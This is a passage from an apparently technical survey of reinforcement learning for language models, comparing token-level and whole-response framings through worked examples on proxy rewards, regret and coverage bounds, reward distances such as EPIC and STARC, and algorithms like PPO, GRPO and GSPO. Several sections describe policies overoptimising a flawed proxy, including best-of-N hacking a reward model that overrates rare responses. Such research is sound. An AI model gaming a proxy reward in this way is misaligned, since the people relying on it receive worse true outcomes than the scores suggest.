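Karwowski and colleagues don't compare the framings, but the four-response example is small enough that we can compare them by hand. Let the true reward be 1 for aa only, and let the proxy be 1 for any response that begins with a. Any change of policy is a combination of three basic changes, which are at right angles to one another in both framings. The table shows the effect of moving one unit of probability.

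| Change | True return | Proxy return | Squared length, responses | Squared length, token occupancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from ba and bb to aa and ab, evenly | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| from ab to aa | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| from bb to ba | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first change alters four response probabilities by 0.5 each, which gives a squared length of 1. The token-level occupancy measure also has two entries for the first token, which change by 1 each and add 2 to the squared length. The other two changes don't affect the first-token entries, so their lengths stay the same.

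Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the effects of change $i$ on the two returns, and let $\ell_i$ be its squared length. The cosine is then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i / \ell_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2 / \ell_i}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2 / \ell_i}}$$

- Over responses, this is $0.5 / \sqrt{0.75 \times 1} = 1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.577$, an angle of 55 degrees.
- Over token-level occupancies, it is $\tfrac16 / \sqrt{\tfrac{7}{12} \times \tfrac13} = 1/\sqrt7 \approx 0.378$, an angle of 68 degrees.

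The linear map between the simplex and the token-level polytope preserves returns, so each reward ranks the policies the same way in both framings. But the map stretches some directions more than others.

The stretching can even decide whether the true return rises at first. For example, if the true reward stays the same and the proxy gives 1 to aa, 0 to ab, and 2 to both ba and bb, the angle between the two rewards is 100 degrees over responses and 73 degrees over token occupancies. Starting from the uniform policy, steepest ascent on the proxy over responses lowers the probability of aa, and with it the true return, while steepest ascent over token occupancies raises both.

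The gap widens quickly as responses get longer. Suppose every response has ten tokens, each a or b, and the true reward gives one point if the first token is a and another if the last token is a. One proxy rewards only the first token, and another rewards only the last. Both are 45 degrees from the true reward when measured over responses, but over token occupancies the first-token proxy is 88 degrees away and the last-token proxy is 2 degrees away. The projection gives the shortest token-level reward vector that ranks policies the same way. Rewarding the first token requires entries at a single prefix, while rewarding the last requires them at all 512 nine-token prefixes, so the last-token part accounts for most of the true reward vector's length.

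Some of the theory doesn't depend on these lengths. The corners of the polytope are still the deterministic behaviours, the same policies are optimal, and an angle of 0 still means equivalent rewards. Theorem 1 also holds in both framings, provided $\theta$ is measured in the framing in use. But "within 60 degrees of the proxy" describes a different set of possible true rewards in each framing, and steepest ascent follows a different path and stops at a different point.

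The first of the two optimisation methods in the experiments maximises the reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of each action. Without discounting, the token entropies add up to the entropy of the whole response, so it produces the same policies in both framings. In the maths example, its true return rises from 1.33 to about 1.67 as $\alpha$ shrinks, then falls to 1. The second method's policies do depend on the framing. It picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q^*$ is the best achievable return after that action. With a reward of 1 for aa and $\alpha = 1$, it writes aa with probability 0.48 if it chooses whole responses and 0.53 if it chooses tokens.

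For text, it seems better to choose a weight for each response than to count every response equally. If we weight responses by their probability under the reference policy, the cosine becomes the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use. The formula of Liu, Sun and Zheng, with $r = \cos\theta$, then gives the worst true gain among rewards within the angle $\theta$.

### What a small average error guarantees

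A developer rarely knows the angle, but can estimate how accurately a reward model scores responses from the reference policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much regret a given error permits in the response-level bandit. For one prompt, they measure the error as

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat R(y) - R(y))^2\right]$$

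where $\hat R$ is the learned reward.

A small $\varepsilon$ does not by itself guarantee anything about the policy that maximises $\hat R$. Suppose the best true reward is 1 and the reward model is exact except on one response, which has a reference probability of $10^{-12}$, a true reward of 0 and a learned reward just above 1. Then $\varepsilon$ is about $10^{-6}$, but the policy that maximises $\hat R$ always produces that response and gets a true reward of 0.

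The missing quantity is coverage, which Huang and colleagues measure with a coefficient $C^\pi$. This is the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the policy's own responses, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A low value means that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers the policy's responses well. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute reward error under $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$.

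For a policy that always writes $y$, the coefficient is $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. If $p_{\min}$ is the smallest reference probability of any response, applying the inequality to the best response and to the one that maximises the proxy bounds the regret by $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{p_{\min}}$. This bound holds however strongly the proxy is optimised, but it is useless for text. Among $10^{94}$ possible responses, at least one has a probability of $10^{-94}$ or less, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires $\varepsilon$ to be below $5 \times 10^{-49}$.

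The guarantee becomes useful if we compare with a policy that the reference model covers well. Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses are correct, and the comparison policy is the reference model restricted to those. The comparison policy's coefficient is then 5, however many correct responses there are. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the average reward error under that policy is at most about 0.022.

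Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee regret much below $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. For any method and any coefficient $C$ from 16 up to the largest possible, some combination of a true reward, a reward model and a comparison policy with a coefficient of at most $C$ gives regret of at least $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}/4$. They also give a method that matches this bound up to a constant. It samples many responses and selects among them to approximate the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty.

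Best-of-N, the usual alternative, draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest learned score. A larger $N$ makes the sample more likely to contain a good response, but also more likely to contain a rare one that the reward model overrates. The upper bound on its regret therefore contains a term proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. Even with the best $N$, its worst-case regret shrinks only like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ if some response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the reference policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ then gives a regret of 0.01, compared with 0.001 if regret shrank in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while that of the penalised method didn't decline.

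Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that a well-tuned best-of-N nevertheless mostly did better in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed. They attribute this mismatch with the theory to its measure of error, $\varepsilon$, which changes if every learned score is doubled, even though best-of-N still selects the same response. They instead use the pairwise error, which is how often the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two reference responses is better. It counts half a disagreement when one reward ties the responses and the other does not. If this error is small, a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal for the win rate, the share of comparisons with reference responses that its output wins, but it can still hack the reward if $N$ is too large.

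However, a small pairwise error doesn't limit the loss in expected true reward. Suppose 99% of reference responses have true rewards between 0 and 1 and the other 1% have a true reward of 100. If the proxy ranks that 1% last and the rest correctly, the pairwise error is about 2%. The response the proxy ranks highest has a true reward 99 points below the best, but its win rate is only half a percentage point below the best possible. Whether this proxy is acceptable depends on whether the size of that 99-point gap is meaningful. If people only compare responses, their choices may not show how much better the best ones are.

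As with Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee, treating generation as a token-by-token process doesn't tighten these bounds when the score comes at the last token. An error measured on per-token rewards is even less informative, because reward shaping can make it as large as we like without changing how any two policies compare.

### Distances between rewards

Other researchers have looked for a distance between rewards that predicts regret without training a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, which removes the effect of shaping from both rewards and then computes the correlation $\rho$ between them. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

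EPIC removes shaping by averaging rewards over pairs of states drawn independently. In text, nearly all such pairs are impossible transitions. The four-response tree has seven states, counting the finished responses, and only six of the 49 ordered pairs consist of a prefix followed by the same prefix with one more token. EPIC would therefore require a learned reward to score jumps between unrelated texts. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes this objection for MDPs in general and proposes DARD, which uses the real transitions. But one term in DARD's formula can still pair a state with the successor of a different state, such as the prefix a with the response ba.

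*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of distances that avoids this. Each one removes from both rewards everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, rescales them to a standard size, and measures the distance between the results. One way to do the first step is to shape the reward with the value function of any fixed policy.

In the bandit, these differences mostly disappear. All three approaches subtract an average score for the prompt, rescale and compare. The remaining choices are how much weight to give each response and how to measure the gap. With equal weights, EPIC's correlation is the cosine of the angle between the rewards in the simplex, so the two rewards that are 55 degrees apart have an EPIC distance of 0.46.

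Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on regret. If $\pi'$ scores at least as high as $\pi$ under the proxy, then the true return lost by switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, divided by the range between the best and worst true returns, is at most a constant $U$ times the distance. There is always a pair of such policies for which this ratio is at least another constant times the distance. EPIC gives neither bound.

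In randomly generated MDPs with 32 states and stochastic transitions, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. STARC differs from these partly in ignoring how a reward is divided among the possible next states. In text generation, each token leads to only one possible next state, so STARC's advantage may be smaller. The distance is also difficult to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot arm, the estimate for two equivalent rewards was 0.90 when the true distance was 0, though the estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

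The constant $U$ depends on the environment and can be very large for text. In the example with a million correct responses and one overrated wrong one, the angle is 0.001 radians and the loss is the entire range, so $U$ has to be about 1,000 if the angle is used as the distance.

Another member of the family avoids this growth. It is the largest gap between the two rewards on any single response, after each reward is centred and divided by its range. A policy's two rescaled returns can't differ by more than this gap, so $U = 2$ works for any number of responses. In the same example the gap is almost 1, which correctly flags the proxy as unsafe. But to compute the gap, a developer would have to find the one response the proxy overrates, which random sampling would almost certainly miss.

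## Are regret bounds better in one framing than in the other?

If a learner gets the same feedback in both framings, its lowest achievable regret is also the same. Published bounds for the two framings still differ, sometimes by enormous factors, mostly because of differences in the assumed feedback and in how well the reference policy covers good responses. Regret here means the total over $K$ episodes. In each episode, the learner tries one response and sees its true score.

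### Counting every arm or every state

A tabular bound treats every arm or state as unrelated to the others, so trying one response gives no information about any other. For a bandit with $N$ arms and scores between 0 and 1, the best regret bounds grow like $\sqrt{NK}$. For an MDP with unknown transitions, they grow like $\sqrt{|S||A|K}$ times a power of the episode length.

With a vocabulary of $V = 50{,}000$ tokens and responses of $H = 100$ tokens, the bandit has $V^H$ arms, or about $10^{470}$. The token-level MDP has only 0.002% more pairs of a prefix and a next token than the bandit has arms. Regret over $K$ episodes can't exceed $K$, so either bound is informative only after about $10^{470}$ episodes. But developers have substantially improved very large models with tens of thousands of samples, as *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and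 colleagues, 2025) points out.

A KL penalty doesn't help much here. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) measures regret on the return minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. It proves an upper bound of order $(N/\beta)\log^2 K$ and a lower bound of order $(N/\beta)\log K$, so no algorithm can avoid the factor $N$. For tabular MDPs with the same penalty, Zhao and colleagues cite an algorithm that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after about $H^5|S|^2|A|/(\beta\varepsilon)$ episodes, and in the tree $|S|^2|A|$ is about $10^{935}$.

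Regret bounds often contain extra factors of $|S|$ when the learner has to estimate where each action leads. A robot in an unfamiliar building, for example, must find out which door leads to which room as well as which rooms contain a reward. In text generation the transitions are known, so the learner only has to find out which responses are rewarded.

This is also why learning is equally hard in both framings when the score arrives at the end. A learner can use a bandit method to choose a complete response, then write it out token by token. It can also use a token-level method to choose all the tokens before submitting any, because it knows every prefix it will pass through and gets no feedback until the response is complete. Neither conversion changes the responses submitted or the scores observed. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi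 and Rohatgi, 2025) accordingly calls the problem statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit.

### Guessing a password

Suppose exactly one 100-token response earns a reward. If the learner observes only whether the whole response is correct, each wrong guess rules out one string, and the learner may have to try all $V^H$ strings.

Now suppose the checker also reports the position of the first mistake. The learner can find the first token within $V$ guesses, keep it, and move on to the second. It needs at most $V \times H$ guesses, or 5 million. (If the checker judged every position separately, 50,000 guesses would be enough, because each guess would test all 100 positions at once.)

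A reference policy also helps, even when the learner receives only a final verdict. If the policy writes the password with probability $p$, the learner needs about $1/p$ samples on average. When the policy picks the right next token with probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps, $p$ is $0.9^{100}$, so the learner needs about 38,000 samples. If the learner also receives first-mistake reports, it can restart from the longest prefix they have confirmed, so it wastes only one sample per mistake.

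| Feedback | Blind guessing, at most | Right token has probability 0.5, on average | Right token has probability 0.9, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| verdict on the whole response | $10^{470}$ | $10^{30}$ | 38,000 |
| position of the first mistake | 5 million | 101 | 12 |

None of these numbers depends on the framing. A bandit learner that receives the position of the first mistake along with the score can follow the same strategy. A token-level learner that receives a reward only at the end needs as many guesses as the bandit learner in the top row.

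### The claim that the token-level MDP is superior

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) argues that the token-level MDP is better than the bandit. It scores each response by $\log \pi^*(y \mid x)$, where $\pi^*$ is a powerful language model. Each token's reward is the log of its probability under $\pi^*$, so the token rewards add up to the response's score. The paper assumes that some response has probability at least $V^{-\xi}$ under $\pi^*$, where $\xi$ is usually much smaller than $H$. By Proposition 3.2, finding the best response then takes $V^H$ tries with whole-response scores, but only $V^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ with token rewards.

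On each path, the proof marks the first prefix whose probability falls below $V^{-\xi}$. Adding tokens can't make a prefix more probable, so the best response never passes through a marked prefix, and the learner can discard everything beyond a marked prefix after one try. Zhong and colleagues count at most $V^{\xi+1}$ marked prefixes and remaining candidates.

That count seems to be too low by a factor of up to $H$. There can be $V^\xi$ prefixes above the threshold at every length, each with $V$ possible next tokens, so a safe bound is $H \cdot V^{\xi+1}$. The password is a counterexample to the smaller count. If the judge puts nearly all its probability on the password, $\xi$ is close to 0 and the proposition implies success after roughly 50,000 tries, but a learner can need nearly 5 million in the worst case. The corrected bound is still far below $V^H$, so the large gap between the two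 kinds of feedback remains.

But the gap comes entirely from the token rewards. If the token-level MDP gave the same total reward only at the last token, the learner would again need up to $V^H$ tries. Conversely, a bandit learner that received all 100 token scores after each response could use the discarding strategy. The token rewards also have to be informative. Any split with the right totals leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the strategy requires that rewards are never positive, so that a prefix with a bad running total can't recover.

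Coverage could replace the token rewards here. If the best response has probability 1/1,000 under the judge, the corrected bound with token rewards is 5 billion tries. A learner that could sample from the judge would draw the best response about once in 1,000 samples and would need only final scores.

Zhong and colleagues also analyse the more usual case, where the data are comparisons of whole responses. They assume that each token's reward is a linear function of known features. Their bound on the shortfall adds up a measure of uncertainty over all the tokens that the best policy writes, and it typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons. If we treat the response as one action whose features are the sum of its token features, the same argument gives a bound that uses the uncertainty of that sum. By the triangle inequality, this is never larger than the sum of the tokens' uncertainties,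 so the bandit bound is at least as good.

Their practical method did beat PPO on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with a length-controlled win rate of 27.0% against 19.5%. It took token rewards from a DPO-trained model and added a score for the whole response. This changed the total reward as well as when it was given, so we can't tell from this result alone whether the token-level formulation caused the improvement.

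### Scores for steps or only for outcomes

In process supervision, the learner gets a score for each step, and in outcome supervision it gets only the total. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* compares them for a fixed dataset of $n$ episodes. Its method finds step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals in half of the data. It then labels the steps in the other half with those rewards and runs any algorithm that expects step-by-step scores. For every policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated return is at most of order

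$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $\mathcal R$ is a finite set of candidate rewards that includes the true one. The coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ compares how often $\pi$ and the policy that collected the data take each action in each state, and is the largest such ratio.

Surprisingly, this weak form of coverage is enough. The proof uses the Markov property to rule out errors in the step rewards that cancel in the recorded episodes but not under another policy. Suppose many recorded paths lead into the same room, and the accumulated error differs from path to path. What happens after the room doesn't depend on how the robot got there, so later errors can't systematically cancel those differences, which would show up in the episode totals.

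For example, suppose a robot passes through 100 rooms in a fixed order and picks one of two doors in each. If the data come from uniformly random choices, a policy that always takes the left door has $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. The theorem needs only this ratio, even though the all-left path is $2^{100}$ times as likely under the policy as in the data.

In a tree of tokens, this advantage disappears. The last prefix plus the last token is the whole response, so covering that pair means covering the response. At an earlier prefix, the ratio is an average of the ratios for the responses that pass through it, so it can't exceed the largest of them. $C_{\text{sa}}$ therefore equals the largest ratio over whole responses. The paper acknowledges that the two kinds of coverage essentially coincide in the token-level setup.

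The bandit framing gives a better bound in this case, because applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality directly to whole-response errors gives the same expression without the factor $H^{3/2}$. For 100 tokens, that factor is 1,000, so the token-level bound requires a million times as much data for the same guarantee.

The paper concludes that learning from a fixed dataset is statistically no harder with outcome supervision than with process supervision, up to powers of $H$. This is consistent with the password example, where first-mistake reports cut the number of guesses from $10^{470}$ to 5 million, because the password learner chooses each guess after seeing the previous report. In a fixed dataset of random strings, a report about the hundredth token is useful only if the first 99 are right, which has probability $V^{-99}$, so both kinds of supervision need an impossible amount of data.

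When the learner can generate new text, it can also estimate step rewards by completing a prefix many times and averaging the final scores. The paper proves that the advantage function of any policy, even a poor one, is a valid step reward, but that the Q-function may not be. In the four-response tree, let aa and ab score 0.8, ba score 1 and bb score 0, and let the policy choose every token at random. The value is then 0.8 after a and 0.5 after b. The Q-values add up to $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$ along aa and $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ along ba, so training on them favours aa, the worse response. The advantages add up to each response's score minus the prompt's value of 0.65, which is 0.15 for aa and 0.35 for ba.

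### Bounds for rewards with structure

A useful guarantee for $10^{470}$ responses has to assume that the score of one response tells the learner something about others. The usual way is to give the learner a class of candidate functions that contains the right one. Zhao and colleagues do this in both framings, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

| | Bandit | General MDP |
|---|---|---|
| The class must contain | the true reward | the optimal value function of every step |
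| Further assumption | none | the class is closed under one-step backups |
| Regret, up to constants | $\frac{d_R}{\beta}\log(N_R K)$ | $\frac{H^2 d_F}{\beta}\log(N_F K H)$ |

$N_R$ and $N_F$ measure the sizes of the classes, and $d_R$ and $d_F$ are their eluder dimensions, which measure how often a learner that has fitted all its earlier data can still mispredict new data. For rewards that are linear in $d$ known features, the eluder dimension is roughly $d$, however many responses there are. For the class of all possible passwords, it is about $V^H$, because every untried string might be the password.

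Without a penalty, such regret bounds usually grow like $\sqrt K$. A small error in the estimated reward can make the learner switch entirely to a worse response, so the loss is proportional to the error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$ by episode $k$. With a penalty, the best policy changes smoothly with the reward, and the loss is proportional to the squared error, which shrinks like $1/k$. Summing this loss over $K$ episodes gives a bound that grows like $\log K$.

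As written, the MDP bound is worse by a factor of $H^2$, which is 10,000 for 100 tokens, and $d_F$ is itself a sum over the $H$ steps. This doesn't show that learning token by token is slower, because the MDP proof also covers random and unknown transitions, and the two dimensions describe different classes of functions. For text with a final score, one can get the better bound by using the bandit algorithm and writing its responses out in tokens.

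Both bounds concern the penalised objective. The policy that is best with the penalty falls short of the best true return by at most

$$\beta \log \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*)}$$

where $y^*$ is the best response to the prompt. If $y^*$ has a reference probability of one in a million and $\beta = 0.05$, the shortfall can be as large as 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. A smaller $\beta$ reduces it, but the regret bound grows in proportion to $1/\beta$. Coverage therefore matters here too, although only through a logarithm.

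### Exploring beyond the reference policy

The algorithms of Zhao and colleagues add a bonus to the estimated score of unfamiliar responses. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies the same penalised bandit without using the eluder dimension, and assumes that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. The penalty alone maintains some exploration because, with estimated scores between 0 and 1, the penalised optimum gives each response at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. For $\beta = 0.05$, that factor is only about $2 \times 10^{-9}$.

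*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that online DPO can learn very slowly without an exploration bonus. Online DPO repeatedly samples two responses from the current model, asks which is better, and retrains on all comparisons so far. In a bandit with two responses and a suitable reference policy, it can remain at least 1/8 below the best penalised return for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds when $\beta = 0.01$. Each response in this example is a single action, so the two framings are identical.

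Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. Each round compares a response from the current model with one from the reference policy, and the new term lowers the model's probability of the reference responses sampled so far, which pushes it towards other responses. The term also implements optimism, because a lower log-ratio for a response with a given score corresponds to a higher estimated value for the prompt.

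XPO's guarantee assumes that the class of policies $\Pi$ contains the penalised optimum and that the log-ratios between its policies and the reference policy are bounded. After $K$ rounds, the best policy found is within about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{K}}$$

of the optimum, up to logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores. For one prompt, the coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ comes to a simple sum: we take the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response, and add these up over all responses. It is at most 2 for a class of two policies, but $V^H$ for the class of all policies. Nobody knows the value for a real network.

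The proof covers any MDP with deterministic transitions, even unknown ones, including the token-level MDP. Coverability can be far smaller for state-action pairs than for whole episodes. Xie and colleagues note that the two are equal in the token-level MDP, so the token-level framing doesn't improve the bound for text. The added term, like the DPO loss, uses only the probabilities of whole responses. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other DPO variants with considerably less preference data.

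### Few scores but many samples

XPO's loss is hard to minimise exactly, and nobody knows whether that is possible in polynomial time. Foster and colleagues therefore count how many responses the learner has to generate separately from how many it has to have scored. They work in the bandit, with policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\langle \theta,\, \phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}$$

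where $\phi$ gives $d$ features of a response and $\theta$ is what the learner adjusts. Coverage is now the largest ratio between the probabilities that the penalised optimum and the reference policy give to any response. Call it $C$.

A learner can learn from few scores without good coverage, but it must then generate many responses. In Theorem 2.1, one hidden response earns a high reward. If $d$ is large enough, any algorithm that doesn't have a constant fraction of all responses scored must generate at least about $\min(C,\, e^{1/(2\beta)})$ responses. It can either draw from the reference policy until the hidden response appears or search blindly through the possible values of $\theta$.

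The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and obtains scores for a pair only when the difference between the two responses' features is unlike the differences already scored. It then explores with a reweighted version of the reference policy and ignores estimated rewards where the scored pairs provide too little information. For small $\varepsilon$, the number of scores grows like $d^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ and doesn't depend on $C$, but the number of generated responses is proportional to $C$.

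The token view can reduce that second number. If the penalised optimum makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as the reference policy, $C$ is $2^{100}$, but the ratio at any one token is only 2. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm that explores token by token can replace $C$ with a token-level counterpart. This requires the extra assumption that the optimal policy also has the simple linear form at the level of single tokens. The algorithm must also be able to return to an earlier prefix and continue from there, which for text only means feeding that prefix back into the model.

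## Do training algorithms follow the token view or the whole-response view?

The basic policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, makes the same update in both framings. The algorithms that developers use on large models also estimate values, reuse old samples, clip probability ratios and average over tokens. The result of each step can depend on whether it applies to tokens or whole responses.

### The policy-gradient identity

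REINFORCE samples a response and changes the weights $\theta$ to make that response more likely, in proportion to its score. In the bandit, the expected return for a prompt is $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(x,y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

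The second step holds because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Token-level REINFORCE weights each token's log-probability gradient by the total reward from that token onwards. With a terminal reward and no discount, this weight is $R(x,y)$ at every position, so the token-level and whole-response versions give the same gradient estimate for every sampled response, not just on average.

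In the four-response example with a reward of 1 for ab, the expected return is $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$. Its derivative with respect to the log-odds of starting with a is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.072$. REINFORCE samples ab with probability 0.18 and then raises those log-odds by $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, so its average update is also $0.18 \times 0.4 = 0.072$.

We can also subtract a baseline from the score, such as the average score for the prompt. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0.

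### Scores for responses when tokens have rewards of their own

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where every token has a true but unknown reward. It proves that a response-level score still gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient if the score equals the discounted sum of the true token rewards. In the gradient, each token is weighted by the reward from that token onwards. The proof adds the reward collected before the token, which makes the weight equal to the total for the response. The added reward depends only on the prefix, so it works as a baseline and doesn't bias the estimate.

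The theorem is correct, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the reward model already gets every response's total reward right. He et al. conclude that PPO and similar algorithms can model token-level information, but they mean only that the gradient estimate is unbiased. The estimate can still be very noisy. Suppose each of 100 tokens has an independent reward with variance 1. The weight on the last token has a variance of 1 if the learner receives the token rewards, and 100 if it receives only their total.

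### Values for prefixes, and discounting

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict a value $V(s_t)$ for each prefix. It then usually computes each token's weight, or advantage, with this formula:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{i \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^i\, \delta_{t+i}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and the weight is $R - V(s_t)$. The expected gradient then equals the bandit's, however bad the critic is. A good critic allows smaller values of $\lambda$, which reduce noise. With exact values and $\lambda = 0$, each token gets credit for the change in value it causes. In the example, the value is 0.18 at the prompt, 0.3 after an a and 0 after a b.

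| Sampled response | Token | Score minus prompt average | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | a | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| ab | b | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| aa | first a | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| aa | second a | −0.18 | −0.30 |

Both columns give the same expected gradient, but only the last one gives the failed response credit for starting with *a*, which was a good choice.

The gradient is biased if the critic is wrong and $\lambda$ is below 1. For example, if the critic gives every prefix the same value $c$, only the last $\delta$ is nonzero, and a token $k$ places before the end gets a weight of $\lambda^k (R - c)$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 places before the end gets 0.6% of the last token's weight.

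Discounting has a similar effect. The exact gradient of the discounted return gives every token in a response the same weight, $\gamma^{T-1}R$. The advantage formula leaves out a factor of $\gamma^{t-1}$, so token $t$ gets $\gamma^{T-t}R$ before we subtract any value estimates. In a 500-token response with $\gamma = 0.99$, the last token counts about 150 times as much as the first.

### One ratio per token or one per response

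Generating text is slow, so developers often split a large batch of responses into smaller batches and update the model after each. By the second update, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For a whole response, the exact correction is the product of all its token ratios.

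Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, keeps the ratios separate. It samples $G$ responses to a prompt and maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\left(w_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\right)$$

Here $w_{i,t}$ is the ratio for one token, and $\hat A_i$ is the response's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. All tokens in a response share $\hat A_i$. Clipping removes a token from the gradient once its ratio has risen far enough when $\hat A_i$ is positive, or fallen far enough when $\hat A_i$ is negative. The original algorithm also subtracts a KL penalty.

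Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replace the token ratios with one number per response, the geometric mean:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that the correction should apply to the whole response because the score does, and that a ratio based on a single sampled token only adds noise. The second argument isn't decisive, because the paper's own method also has just one sample of each response. Its ratio $s_i$, the geometric mean of the token ratios, isn't the exact correction either. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the exact ratio is about 21,000, while $s_i$ is 1.01.

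The two methods differ most in their clipping. Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit on $s_i$ to 1.0004, so a well-scoring 1,000-token response can become about 1.5 times as likely before it drops out of the gradient, and a 10,000-token response can become 55 times as likely. GRPO's upper limit was 1.27 for each token, which places practically no limit on how much more likely the whole response can become.

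The researchers compared the methods on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. At equal training compute, the response-level method reached higher training accuracy and did better on maths and programming benchmarks, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. One reason may be specific to mixture-of-experts models. After each update, about 10% of the experts that processed a given response changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO converged normally only when the researchers made the model reuse its earlier choice of experts, a technique they call Routing Replay.

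*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested which part of the response-level method matters. Removing the ratio but keeping the whole-response clipping gave almost the same training curves as the full method. This is plausible because the ratio stays so close to 1 that it hardly changes the gradient. *HISPO* (2026) tries an intermediate approach, with ratios for segments of a response.

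### When token ratios are good enough

Later in 2025, several of the same researchers gave a more favourable account of token ratios in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They write each ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. If all the $\delta_t$ are small, the product of the ratios is roughly $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$, so a sum over token ratios is a first-order approximation to the response-level objective.

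*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact error. Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the responses, $\rho_t$ the ratio for token $t$, and $\rho_{t+1:T}$ the product of all later ratios. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[R \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\right] - \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[R \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)(1 - \rho_{t+1:T})\right]$$

The token-level objective measures the first term. The second term is the error from ignoring how later tokens have changed. In the four-response example, suppose training raises the probability of starting with a and of writing b after it.

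| Start with a | Then b | True gain | Token-level estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.3 → 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
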